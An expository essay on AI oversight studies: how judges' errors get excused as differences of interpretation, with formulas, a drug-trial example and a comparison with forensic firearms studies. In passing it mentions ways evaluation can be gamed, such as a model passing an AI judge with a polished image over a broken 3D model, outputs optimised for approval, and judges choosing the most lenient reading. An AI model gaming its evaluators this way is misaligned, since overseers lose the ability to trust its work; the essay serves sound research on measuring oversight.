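# Mistaking judging errors for legitimate differences of interpretation in AI oversight studies

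## How an oversight study decides that a judge was wrong

An oversight study measures how well people, or AI models standing in for them, can judge the work of an AI system. Researchers ask a judge to accept or reject a set of AI outputs, obtain expert verdicts on the same outputs, and count how often the judge and the experts disagree. A disagreement may be the judge's mistake, or it may arise because the instructions allowed more than one reading and the judge and the experts followed different ones. Researchers who try to tell these cases apart can count a judge as wrong when the instructions were ambiguous, or attribute a disagreement to ambiguity when the judge simply failed to notice a bad output. Each mistake of the second kind makes the judges appear more reliable.

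The wider field, scalable oversight, studies how to supervise systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*). Developers already train language models partly on ratings from people or other models, which makes highly rated kinds of output more common. If the raters approve flawed work, the model learns to produce it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that rejecting a good answer does less harm than endorsing a bad one, because rejection only withholds a reward, while endorsement teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. A false approval is a judge's acceptance of an output that deserved rejection.

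Judges often know less than the AI system they are judging. People who ask a system in plain language to build software may lack the knowledge or time to say exactly what they want, which Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) call the specification gap in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. These users may also be unable to check the result, which is the verification gap. Experts could check more of it, but their time is expensive, and on some subjects there may eventually be no expert who knows more than the system. Researchers have therefore proposed giving judges AI help, such as a model that criticises the output or two models that debate it. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production, so most of what is known about them comes from experiments.

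### Sandwiching

To count a judge's mistakes, an experimenter has to know the right verdicts, but oversight is hardest where nobody knows them. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed getting round this by choosing a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then looking for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgements. Cotra's example was health advice. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, contained a lot of information about symptoms and remedies, perhaps enough to give better advice than strangers on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could.

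Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design with three parties. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack some knowledge or skill needed to do or check it alone. The model has most of the necessary ability but cannot be relied on to use it properly. The experts can evaluate the results and take no part until the end. In the health case, people without medical training would try to get sound advice from a model without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature, and would stop once they were convinced that they had succeeded. Clinicians would then check the result. The study compares the judge's verdict with the experts' verdict, which serves as the reference verdict.

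Their own first experiment simplified this design by using answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a fallible AI assistant. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams, and others were about 5,000-word stories, with a five-minute limit for each story. On the exam questions, participants averaged 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, which scored 66% at best by itself. On the story questions, they averaged 49% alone and 77% with the assistant, which scored 67% by itself. Each task had four participants and each condition had 100 questions, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong participant from each group. Participants were still unreliable judges with the assistant's help. When the group's combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time, and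 participants sometimes accepted confident, plausible falsehoods that they lacked the knowledge to check.

Later studies often use an AI model as the judge. Elasky and colleagues had weaker models decide whether stronger ones had answered correctly. In one pairing, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the model it judged, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5%. In three of five pairings, the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers was 7 to 10 percentage points lower when they heard an independent critic as well as the answering model's defence of its own work. The researchers chose programming problems and grid puzzles because a program can check the answers. A puzzle answer counts as correct only if it matches the hidden solution exactly.

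Experiments like these show whether each verdict was right, but much less about how the judge reached it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that researchers have mostly studied whether judges reach the correct yes-or-no decision, and have paid far less attention to whether a judge who rejects a flawed solution has found the actual flaw. Similarly, a bare "pass" doesn't show what the judge thought the instructions required.

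### Why a judge and an expert may differ

When the judge's verdict differs from the reference verdict, either may be wrong, or the instructions may allow both.

A judge's errors are easiest to recognise when a task has one short answer. *Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026) had an AI system answer 153 data-analysis questions, each with a single number as its answer, and tested automated graders against a person who read every transcript. The person found 72 correct answers. A grader that took the last number in each output as the system's answer recognised 19 of the 72, and with a better method of locating the answer it recognised 62. The difference of 43 arose because the grader had picked out the wrong numbers, not because it had interpreted the questions differently.

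The reference can also be wrong, since experts make mistakes and answer keys contain errors. Zheng and Hsu's reference came from one annotator, who could see the automated grades during part of the review.

Instructions can be open to more than one reading even in mechanical design. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, had AI agents write code for machine parts from written specifications. An automatic grader measured the finished geometry, and an engineer who could not see the grader's verdicts marked 81 of the parts. The two disagreed on 14 parts, ten of them from one task, an L-shaped bracket with a stated base of 60 by 40 millimetres and a wall 8 millimetres thick. The bracket is 40 millimetres deep if the wall stands inside the base and 48 if it stands outside, and the grader and the engineer used different readings. On the other four parts, the grader failed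 work that the engineer passed, and Rodrigues and colleagues treat these as possible errors by the grader.

The count of 14 disagreements therefore combined at least two kinds. Including the bracket lowered the agreement between grader and engineer from 94% of parts to 83%. Rodrigues and colleagues argue that engineering custom favours the 40-millimetre reading. Even if they are right, the engineer's verdicts on the bracket came from reading the specification differently, so they are poor evidence that either party measured badly.

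*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work in PowerPoint, sorts disagreements between its human evaluators and its automated scorer into human mistakes, inaccurate assessments by the AI model inside the scorer, differences of taste over matters such as colour and positioning, and disputes about how much credit partial progress deserves. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that one item may have several correct ratings when criteria are ambiguous or raters disagree on principle. How researchers handle such items affects which AI judge they select and what they conclude about the systems it grades.

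### Why open-ended work leaves more room for interpretation

Bowman and colleagues list the use of "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" as one limit of their experiment. A reader who is unsure what such a question means can often work it out from the answer options. A request for a report, a research plan or a piece of software doesn't come with answer options.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria, so that reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge; for example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define one. The paper calls other fuzzy tasks, including much of research, hard to supervise, meaning that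 human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, judges make many mistakes and experts have the most room to differ in good faith, so anyone counting errors can learn little about the cause of a mismatch from the mismatch alone. A participant in the 2022 experiment noticed that the more a question was open to interpretation, the more the assistant seemed to invent things or rely on weak hints in the text.

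In agentic work, an AI system carries out a long task in many steps and has to make decisions that its instructions never mention. Zhou and colleagues started from one-line requests, such as a wish to build a recipe-sharing platform. Each request was paired with a full requirements document, based on a real website, that covered everything from core functions to business rules. OpenAI's coding tool Codex, working without asking the user any further questions, wrote documents that met 48% of those requirements on average. The rest counted as misses, although a one-line request can hardly have spelled them out. This kind of score measures how far the result is from what the (simulated) user wanted, and it cannot show how many of the misses broke the instructions as written.

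Long tasks are also harder to check. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports results from real freelance projects, with human evaluators deciding whether a client would accept each piece of work. The Center built an AI judge for the same job and tuned it to match the human pass rate on earlier models. On the newer GPT-5.5, the judge passed 17.9% of projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. One architecture brief asked for a floor plan, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was untextured and malformed. Discovering this requires opening the 3D project and inspecting the geometry, so a judge that cannot reliably operate the software would miss it. A judge that never opened the file could still defend a pass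 by pointing out that the brief asked for pictures, and the brief's wording would give that defence some support whether or not the judge had considered it.

### The missing drug trial

An invented case similar to Cotra's health advice shows the same difficulty more simply. Suppose a study instructs an AI system to "Summarise the main findings of recent trials of drug X". The system's summary cites a favourable trial from 20 months ago and omits a trial from 14 months ago that found harm. The judge, who knows less about the drug than the experts, passes the summary, but the experts fail it. The judge replies that "recent" meant the past year, so the trial that found harm was outside the task.

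The instruction gives no number of months, and people use "recent" for anything from weeks to years. An instruction's interpretive latitude is the range of interpretations that its wording and context allow, and each interpretation in that range is an open reading. The held reading is the one the judge was applying when giving the verdict. A one-year limit is an open reading here, but it may not have been the held reading. The judge may have applied it from the start, or may have given the word no thought until the experts objected.

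The defence succeeds only if the wording allows the past-year reading, the judge held that reading at the time, and the summary passes under it. A reading that meets all three conditions is defensible, and a judge who applied it did not err, even if the experts had something else in mind. If the judge reached the verdict some other way, perhaps by never learning that the harmful trial existed, the past-year reading is an excuse made after the fact, however well it fits the dictionary definition. A judging error, in the strict sense, is a verdict that is wrong under every reading the judge could have been applying.

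The researchers have to decide how to record the case. If the judge overlooked the trial, the pass was a false approval of a summary that could mislead a doctor, and the remedy is a better judge or better help for the judge. If the judge was honestly applying a one-year limit, the remedy is a clearer instruction. The instruction, the summary, both verdicts and the judge's stated defence are the same in either case, so the researchers cannot use them to decide whether to accept that defence.

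## How excusing disagreements lowers the measured error rate

Suppose the judge in the drug example never learned of the trial that found harm, but the researchers still accept the defence about the word "recent". They record a difference of interpretation and leave a false approval out of the error count. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and record an error when the judge really was applying a one-year limit. The true cause and the recorded cause of a disagreement can each be either an error or a difference of interpretation, so there are four possible outcomes.

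| True cause of the disagreement | Researchers record an error | Researchers record a difference of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Judging error | Correct record: pE(1 − e) | Masked error: pE × e |
| Difference of reading | Wrongful charge: pA(1 − d) | Correct record: pA × d |

Here pE is the share of all verdicts that are judging errors, and pA is the share that differ from the reference verdict because the judge was applying a defensible reading. The excuse rate, e, is the share of true errors that researchers record as differences of reading, and d is the share of true differences that they record correctly. Adding up everything that researchers record as an error gives:

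recorded error rate = pE(1 − e) + pA(1 − d)

The true error rate is pE. Masked errors lower the recorded rate by pE × e, and wrongful charges raise it by pA(1 − d), so the recorded rate is accurate only if these two amounts are equal. The formula assumes that the reference verdicts are right, and that a judge who agrees with them is right too.

### A study of 1,000 verdicts

In an invented study, judges give 1,000 verdicts, and 200 of them disagree with the reference. Of these 200, 120 are judging errors (pE = 0.12) and 80 are legitimate differences of interpretation (pA = 0.08). The researchers are careful not to blame judges for unclear instructions. They correctly excuse 95% of the legitimate differences (d = 0.95), which is 76, and wrongly count the other four as errors. But they also excuse half of the judging errors (e = 0.5), which is 60, and count the other 60. In total, they count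 64 disagreements as errors and excuse 136.

The published error rate depends on how the researchers treat the 136 excused verdicts. If they count them as correct, the rate is 64 out of 1,000, or 6.4%. If they drop them from the study, it is 64 out of 864, or 7.4%. The true rate is 12%. Dropping the excused verdicts raises the measured rate by only one percentage point because the numerator still omits the 60 masked errors. If the researchers had sorted every case correctly and dropped only the 80 true differences, they would have found 120 errors in 920 verdicts, or 13%.

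Of the 64 charged cases, 60 are real errors, so a colleague who reviewed them would find few unfair charges. The masked errors are all among the 136 excused cases, of which they make up 60, or 44%. An audit that checks only whether the charges are fair will therefore miss nearly everything wrong with this study.

### Agreement on the cases that remain

Researchers can drop the excused cases and report how often the judges and experts agree on the rest. In the example, they agree on 800 of the remaining 864 verdicts, or 93%, compared with 80% of the original 1,000. The next table keeps the same judges and verdicts and changes only the excuse rate.

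| Excuse rate | Recorded error rate, excused cases counted as correct | Agreement with experts, excused cases dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 86.6% |
| 0.25 | 9.4% | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 92.6% |
| 0.75 | 3.4% | 95.9% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 99.5% |

Agreement is highest in the bottom row, where the researchers have excused every error the judges made and only the four wrongful charges remain as disagreements. A reader who sees 99.5% agreement can't tell whether the judges made few errors or the researchers excused them all.

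The dropped cases also probably differ from the ones that stay. A verdict can be excused only if it disagreed with the experts' verdict and the instructions leave some room for another reading. Such verdicts come mostly from open-ended tasks, where judges also make many mistakes. Dropping them shifts the sample towards tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, on which judges tend to do well. The results of a study meant to find out how people cope with difficult oversight then come mostly from easier tasks.

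Excusing a false approval changes only the study's records. A model trained on that approval still received its reward for the bad output.

### Comparing two oversight methods

When researchers compare two methods, this kind of bias matters less only if the excuse rate is about the same for both. Suppose judges using method A are wrong in 12% of their verdicts and judges using method B in 9%, and that true differences of reading are as common and as well recorded as in the example above. If researchers excuse half of A's errors but only a tenth of B's, they will record error rates of 6.4% for A and 8.5% for B, and choose the worse method.

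Excusing the same share of errors under both methods preserves their ranking but shrinks the gap between them. If half of the errors are excused under each method, A and B have measured error rates of 6.4% and 4.9%, so a true difference of 3 points appears as 1.5, which a small study could easily miss.

Unequal excuse rates can also make two equally accurate methods appear to differ. If both have a true error rate of 20%, and their excuse rates are 0.1 and 0.5, their recorded error rates will be 18% and 10%. That 8-point difference is about the size of the benefit that Elasky and colleagues measured when they gave judges an independent critic. Their result avoids this problem because a program checked the answers, but a similar experiment on research reports or software design would be vulnerable to it.

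Excuse rates may differ between methods because a judge who has read a debate or a critique can usually explain a verdict more fully than a judge who worked alone. A fuller explanation makes it easier for researchers to reconstruct a plausible interpretation behind the verdict. Excuse rates may be higher still when a developer has optimised the outputs for approval.

### "Inconclusive" answers in firearms examination

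The closest documented parallel comes from forensic science. Firearms examiners compare microscopic marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. They can answer "identification" (the same gun), "elimination" (different guns) or "inconclusive". Researchers measure their accuracy with black-box studies, in which examiners judge pairs whose origin the researchers already know.

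An inconclusive answer, like a disagreement in an oversight study, has two possible causes. The marks may be too poor for anyone to decide, or the examiner may have missed something visible. An examiner chooses "inconclusive" at the time and so gives no verdict on the source, whereas an oversight judge gives a definite verdict and the disagreement is excused later, but the effect on the measured error rate is much the same.

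*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports an FBI study of 173 volunteer examiners. On pairs of bullets from different guns, the examiners made 20 false identifications, 961 correct eliminations and 1,861 inconclusive decisions. The published false-positive rate is 0.70%, which is 20 divided by all 2,842 decisions. Without the inconclusives, it would be 20 out of 981, or 2.0%. Counting every inconclusive as a failure gives a failure rate of 66%, because examiners correctly eliminated only 34% of the pairs. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) points out that the 0.7% estimate also makes no allowance for the assigned comparisons that examiners left unanswered.

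In *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, Luby and Kadane (2025) recomputed the error rates for the FBI bullet data and for a 2011 study of fingerprint examiners by Ulery and colleagues. Some laboratories forbid examiners to eliminate a gun based on fine individual marks alone, so the bullet figures below cover only examiners who made at least one such elimination.

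| Pairs compared | Inconclusives counted as correct | Inconclusives left out | Inconclusives counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, different guns | 0.8% | 1.8% | 58% |
| Bullets, same gun | 3.6% | 4.6% | 25% |
| Fingerprints, different fingers | 0.1% | 0.2% | 21% |
| Fingerprints, same finger | 7.5% | 14.2% | 55% |

The original studies had both used the rule in the first column, which gives the lowest rate in every row.

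### The dispute over how to count them

Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to inconclusive answers, and that such an answer can be a mistake. Epstein (2020), who called their paper disturbing, had sat on a jury that convicted two men in a case with firearms evidence. He recalled that no juror had asked a question about that evidence during deliberations. A high rate of inconclusive answers limits the error rate that a study can report. If examiners called 95 of every 100 pairs inconclusive, and the researchers counted those answers as correct, the error rate could not exceed 5% even if every remaining answer was wrong. Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2020), in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, noted that under the profession's rules an examiner could answer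 "inconclusive" for an entire career without ever making an error.

Dror and Scurich wanted inconclusive decisions to count as errors when they failed to meet some established standard. One way to set the standard is to ask a panel of experts whether each pair carried enough information for a definite answer. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) summarises the objections to this. If the panel decides that a pair was undecidable, an examiner who correctly says "different guns" is counted as wrong. Another panel, or the same panel on another day, might decide otherwise, and a panel can be confidently wrong about the source. Guyll and colleagues prefer to treat inconclusive answers as neither correct nor incorrect, since an examiner who gives one makes no claim about where the bullet or cartridge came from. Other critics, including Arkes and Koehler,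 have argued that error rates can ignore inconclusive answers.

Researchers had the same argument about handwriting. In a study by Hicklin and colleagues, document examiners wrongly attributed two samples to one writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions, a rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that keeping inconclusive decisions in the denominator effectively counts them as correct, and that the rate without them is 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that inconclusives aren't counted as correct, because including them lowers the reported rate of right answers as well as the rate of wrong ones. They added that the study had published the rate Kukucka wanted, along with several others.

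This reply is good for anyone who reads all the figures. Guyll and colleagues, for example, report that examiners correctly recognised 99.1% of non-matching pairs excluding inconclusives and 63.5% including them. But a court, or a developer choosing an oversight method, that looks only at the error rate can be misled.

Guyll and colleagues also show how leaving cases out can distort a comparison. They imagine one technique that identifies all of 100 matching pairs and another that identifies one and calls the other 99 inconclusive. Without the inconclusives, both techniques score 100%. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in their own results. Cartridge cases from Beretta pistols usually carry fewer marks than those from HiPoint pistols and are harder to compare. With inconclusives left out, examiners recognised 99.8% of matching Beretta pairs and 100% of matching HiPoint pairs.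 With inconclusives included, the figures were 87.4% and 99.3%. Examiners had called most of the difficult Beretta pairs inconclusive, so leaving those pairs out nearly erased the difference between the guns. Guyll and colleagues do think leaving inconclusives out is useful for comparing examiners' skill across studies of very unequal difficulty.

### Which cases examiners set aside

In the data of Guyll and colleagues, inconclusive answers made up 35.9% of decisions on non-matching pairs but only 6.5% on matching ones. Leaving them out might have done limited harm if they had been spread evenly across both kinds of pair. According to Iowa State University's *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method*, the psychologists Smith and Wells reanalysed the same experiment and concluded that ordinary human error could not explain the imbalance.

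Laboratory rules against eliminations explain part of the imbalance. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" because of such a rule is following instructions, so these answers are the closest thing in the forensic data to a legitimate difference of interpretation. But only 7% of the examiners in the FBI study worked under such a rule, and Hofmann and colleagues found that laboratory policy could not explain the whole imbalance in the studies they reviewed.

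An oversight study could have a similar imbalance. If researchers excuse false approvals more readily than false rejections, the recorded rate of false approvals, the more harmful error, will fall more.

Luby and Kadane tried to estimate how many inconclusives came from the examiners and how many from the evidence. Inconclusives probably come from the evidence if every examiner finds the same few pairs inconclusive, and from the examiners if a few of them call everything inconclusive while their colleagues reach definite answers on the same pairs. They measured how much the rate of inconclusive answers varied between examiners and between pairs, and attributed to the examiners a share of the inconclusives equal to their share of the total variation. That share was 87% for non-matching bullets, after a statistical adjustment for examiners seeing different pairs, and 20% for non-matching fingerprints.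 Counting those shares as failures gave failure rates of 51% for bullets and 4.2% for fingerprints, compared with published error rates of under 1% for both.

These failure rates partly reflect differences in how cautious examiners are, and caution may be reasonable, so the rates don't estimate how often examiners are careless or incompetent. The calculation does show that one rule for all inconclusives cannot be right for both fields, because most inconclusives depended on the examiner in the bullet study and on the evidence in the fingerprint study. Oversight researchers make the same kind of assumption about their own data when they treat every disagreement over wording alike.

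The option of answering "inconclusive" may also change how examiners behave under test. The Houston Forensic Science Center slips mock evidence into its examiners' routine work, and some examiners have spotted it. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that a 2025 analysis by Scurich and colleagues found examiners were 43.5% more likely to call an item inconclusive when they realised it was a test. The evidence is thin because the laboratory had 11 examiners, only three of whom identified mock samples, and the journal that published the analysis has opened an investigation after complaints about it. If the finding holds, declared tests measure error rates when examiners are more guarded than in casework, where they have to decide more of the difficult pairs.

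## What makes a reading of the instructions defensible

For a reading to be defensible, the instructions must allow it, the judge must have held it when giving the verdict, and it must lead to that verdict. A reading can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third.

In the drug example, the summary cited a favourable trial from 20 months ago and omitted one from 14 months ago that found harm. The judge defended passing the summary by saying that "recent" meant the past year.

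### Testing the past-year defence

The past year is certainly a defensible reading of "recent". The BMJ Group (2025) describes an analysis of 1,000 biomedical articles that used phrases such as "recent study" about a work they cited. The most common age of the cited work was one year, the median was four years, and 18% were at least ten years old. The median was around two years in critical care and infectious diseases, but ranged from 8.5 to 14 years in nephrology, veterinary medicine and dentistry. These figures show how authors describe their references, and a doctor may want something different from a summary, but a one-year limit is well within ordinary use.

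The defence fails anyway, because the summary doesn't pass under a one-year limit or any other. Citing the 20-month-old trial as recent requires a limit of at least 20 months, but omitting the 14-month-old trial requires a limit of less than 14 months. With a 12-month limit, both trials are too old, and the summary has presented an old trial as a recent one. With a 24-month limit, both are recent, and the summary has left one out.

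Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, distinguish ambiguous words, which have several separate meanings, from vague words, which have one meaning with no sharp boundary. Their example of a vague word is "tall". People can disagree about where tallness begins, but anyone who counts 180 centimetres as tall must also count 185. "Recent" is vague in this way, so a reader may put the limit almost anywhere but cannot count an older trial as recent while excluding a newer one.

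The judge could revise the defence by saying that the summary must include trials within the one-year limit but may also include older ones. This differs from the judge's first reading, and the wording supports it poorly. A doctor who asks for recent trials and receives a favourable one from 20 months ago will assume that no later trial contradicted it. The defence also requires that the judge was already applying this more elaborate rule when judging the summary.

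Researchers can reject the original defence using only the instruction, the summary and the dates of the trials, without knowing what the judge was thinking. It therefore makes sense to check whether a reading leads to the verdict before trying to find out whether the judge held it.

### Ambiguous instructions and mistaken verdicts

Ambiguity is a property of the instruction, so showing that an instruction was ambiguous does not show that the judge's decision was right. The rest of this section uses "ambiguous" in the everyday sense that includes vagueness. The word "recent", for example, is unclear before any judge reads it, and it stays unclear however carefully the judge works.

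Answers to a single item can include both legitimate differences of interpretation and mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) gives an example in which 100 people judged whether the sentence "Technological advances generally come in waves that crest and eventually subside" made a second sentence, "Advances in electronics come in waves", true. Of these, 82 said that it did, 17 said that it left the matter open, and one said that it made the second sentence false. Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement to different views of how electronics relates to technological advances in general. That explains the first two answers, but it is hard to find a reading in which the sentences contradict each other, so the last answer was probably a mistake.

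The L-shaped bracket from the machine-part study could be 40 or 48 millimetres deep, depending on where the wall stood. If a grader had passed a bracket 44 millimetres deep, the ambiguity of the specification would not have justified that decision either, because neither reading allows that depth.

### How each condition can fail

In each of the four variations below, the judge passes a summary that omits the harmful trial from 14 months ago, and the experts fail it. The judge later justifies the pass by citing a one-year limit.

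| Version | Do the instructions permit a one-year limit? | Was the judge applying it? | Does the summary pass under it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year limit stated | No | Yes | Yes | Error |
| Failed search | Yes | No | Yes | Error |
| Unchecked date | Yes | Yes | No | Error |
| Consistent one-year limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Defensible |

In the first version, the instruction asks for "recent trials (past two years)", but the summary covers only the past 12 months. The judge, who is used to writing annual reviews, notes "past 12 months" before starting and checks the summary against that limit. The judge is sincere and consistent but has misread the instruction.

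The second version restores the original wording and keeps the summary that covers only the past 12 months. This time the judge wrote "searched back two years, nothing missing", but the search had missed the harmful trial, so the verdict was wrong by the judge's own standard. A one-year limit is also a permitted reading, and a different judge could have passed the same summary by applying it. That is a reason for leniency, but an oversight study measures judges, and this judge's search would probably have missed a similar trial from six months ago too.

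The third version uses the original summary, with its favourable trial from 20 months ago. The judge writes down a one-year limit, which is permissible, but then fails to apply it and passes the summary without checking the trial's date.

In the last version, the judge's reading is defensible. The instruction gives no number of months, and the experts had assumed a two-year limit. The summary covers two trials, four and nine months old. Before reading the summary, the judge writes down a one-year limit, searches for trials from that period, finds those two and confirms that the summary reports them properly.

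These cases also refine the definition of a judging error. A judge "could have been applying" a reading only if the instructions allow it and it fits the evidence of what the judge did. For example, if the notes show a two-year search, the judge's decision can't be defended by citing the one-year limit.

### Similar tests in American law

American courts sometimes accept a government agency's interpretation of its own unclear rules. The Supreme Court's *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) set limits on this practice that resemble the conditions above. The rule must still be ambiguous after a court has studied its text, structure, history and purpose, and the agency's interpretation must fall within the remaining ambiguity. The interpretation must also reflect the agency's considered judgement, which excludes a "convenient litigating position" adopted to defend an earlier decision.

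The case concerned a veteran, James Kisor, whose disability benefits could be backdated if the government had overlooked "relevant" service records. A lower court found "relevant" ambiguous because it could mean records that undermined the reason for the original refusal, or records that related to the claim more broadly. The Supreme Court sent the case back, partly because the lower court had declared the rule ambiguous too soon. Researchers would make the same mistake if they called "recent" ambiguous just because it has no fixed length. The rest of the instructions, the examples given to judges and the purpose of the summary may narrow its meaning.

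The ruling leaves room for some interpretations offered late. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court had accepted one that an agency first stated in a legal brief, because the agency was not a party to the dispute and was answering the court's own request. A judge in an oversight study who explains a verdict late may likewise be telling the truth, especially if a researcher asked for the explanation before anyone mentioned a disagreement.

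Another ruling deals more directly with whether someone held a reading at the time. Elberg's *Supreme Court maintains focus on defendant’s subjective beliefs in False Claims Act* describes a 2023 decision about two pharmacy chains accused of overcharging public health programmes. The programmes paid no more than a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price, and the chains had reported their retail prices while offering many customers discounts. A lower court had ruled that the chains could not have knowingly made false claims if their claims fit a reasonable interpretation of the phrase, even one the chains had never believed. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the law concerned what the chains believed when they submitted the claims.

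The Supreme Court left a harder case undecided. Justice Kavanaugh had asked about a company that sees three possible interpretations, one safe, one more aggressive and one very aggressive but still reasonable in its view, and chooses the last. An oversight judge who deliberately chose the most lenient reading the instructions leave open would meet all three conditions. A judge who always did this could approve a lot of bad work without making any judging errors. Researchers who want to detect this need to record how demanding a judge's readings are as well as how accurately the judge applies them.

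### The defence that the finding was not a "main" one

The instruction asked for the "main findings" of recent trials, so the judge might argue instead that the harm was not a main finding. The dates are no evidence against this argument, because importance doesn't depend on age. A summary could properly include an important trial from 20 months ago and omit a minor one from 14 months ago.

Whether the reading is defensible depends on what "main findings of recent trials" means. It may mean the main findings of each trial, in which case the summary should have reported something from the omitted trial, even if the harm was a secondary result. Or it may mean the main findings of the trials as a group, which would allow the system to leave out a small study that found a few mild headaches. If the trial had found serious harm, that would be hard to call a minor finding in a summary for doctors.

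Even if the harm was mild enough for the defence to be plausible, the judge must have been applying that reading, and a judge who had never heard of the trial could not have decided that its findings were unimportant. That judge could have been applying a past-year limit, because searching only the past year excludes all older trials, even those the judge doesn't know about. But the judge could have applied the "main findings" reading only as a general rule, such as ignoring trials with fewer than 100 patients.

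### Who decides

Researchers need a way to decide whether a reading is defensible and whether the judge held it. They could consider whether the judge later endorses the reading, whether the judge's peers endorse it, what the writer of the instruction intended, or how a competent reader would understand the words.

Judges know most directly how they reached their verdicts, and they usually have little to gain by withdrawing them. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses such withdrawals to define error. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first made the second true, made it false or did neither, and gave a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations anonymously, including their own. A label counted as an error if no annotator who had given it still accepted their own explanation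 for it.

The annotators saw one another's explanations before reconsidering, so some may have changed their minds without having made an error. In the drug example, a judge who honestly applied a one-year limit might later decide that two years was more sensible and withdraw the pass. This standard would then count a defensible reading as an error. It also misses errors that the judge hasn't discovered, since a judge who still doesn't know about the harmful trial will keep endorsing the pass. And a judge whose pay depends on a low error rate can keep that rate low by endorsing all their earlier judgments.

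If several peers independently accept a reading, the wording probably permits it, because they have no verdict of their own to protect, though they can still accept a mistaken one. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also recorded whether at least two of the other three annotators accepted each explanation. In one item, the first sentence said that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second said that preprints could cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text said 5 or 6 cents. That annotator later rejected the explanation, but two of the other three accepted it. The annotator was right to reject it, because "as low as" gives a minimum price and leaves the maximum open.

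Peers in an oversight study may share the judge's ignorance. Other non-experts who had never heard of the harmful trial would probably endorse the pass. A researcher who wanted a low error rate could also recruit peers with the same training as the judge, or require fewer endorsements.

The case for following the writer's intention is that people write instructions to get something they want, and they know best what that is. In *Kisor*, four justices gave a similar reason for deferring to agencies, which they thought were better placed to reconstruct what their rules originally meant. But writers often fail to express what they intend. If the person who asked for the summary wanted only trials with more than 1,000 patients and never said so, a judge who accepted a smaller trial would be wrong by this standard, though it would be unreasonable to blame the judge. A researcher who wrote the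 study's instructions could also easily abuse the standard by claiming, after seeing the verdicts, that "recent" had meant whatever gives the better result. The petitioner in *Kisor* argued that deference encourages agencies to write vague rules and settle their meaning later. The same four justices found no real evidence of this and thought that agencies had strong incentives to be clear, but a researcher may not have those incentives.

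The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in *The Theory of Legal Interpretation* (1899) that the general test should be what the words would mean if a "normal speaker of English" used them in the same circumstances, rather than what the writer intended. Both parties to a contract know that the other will understand the words that way, so neither can complain when a court does the same. Otherwise a losing party could escape the contract by claiming a private meaning. Holmes would not have let the parties prove, for example, that they had secretly agreed to write "five hundred feet" when they meant 100 inches. The test does allow for local and professional usage, which matters if "recent" covers a shorter period in critical care than in dentistry.

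A competent reader cannot always settle what an instruction refers to. If two trials have the same name and the instruction asks for a summary of one, general usage doesn't show which one the writer meant. Holmes accepted evidence of intention for proper names, citing a contract in which the buyer and seller had different ships of the same name in mind. The competent-reader standard can also excuse someone who never held the reading in question, as it did in the lower court's ruling on the pharmacies.

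Since the competent reader is imaginary, a researcher with a stake in the result can claim that this reader would hold almost any view. Asking a language model doesn't remove the problem, because the researcher can choose the model after seeing which reading it gives. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that judges have already used such models to find the ordinary meaning of legal terms, and that AI judges given the same broadly worded rules often reach different verdicts. In one case, a panel of models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counted as humanity's benefit.

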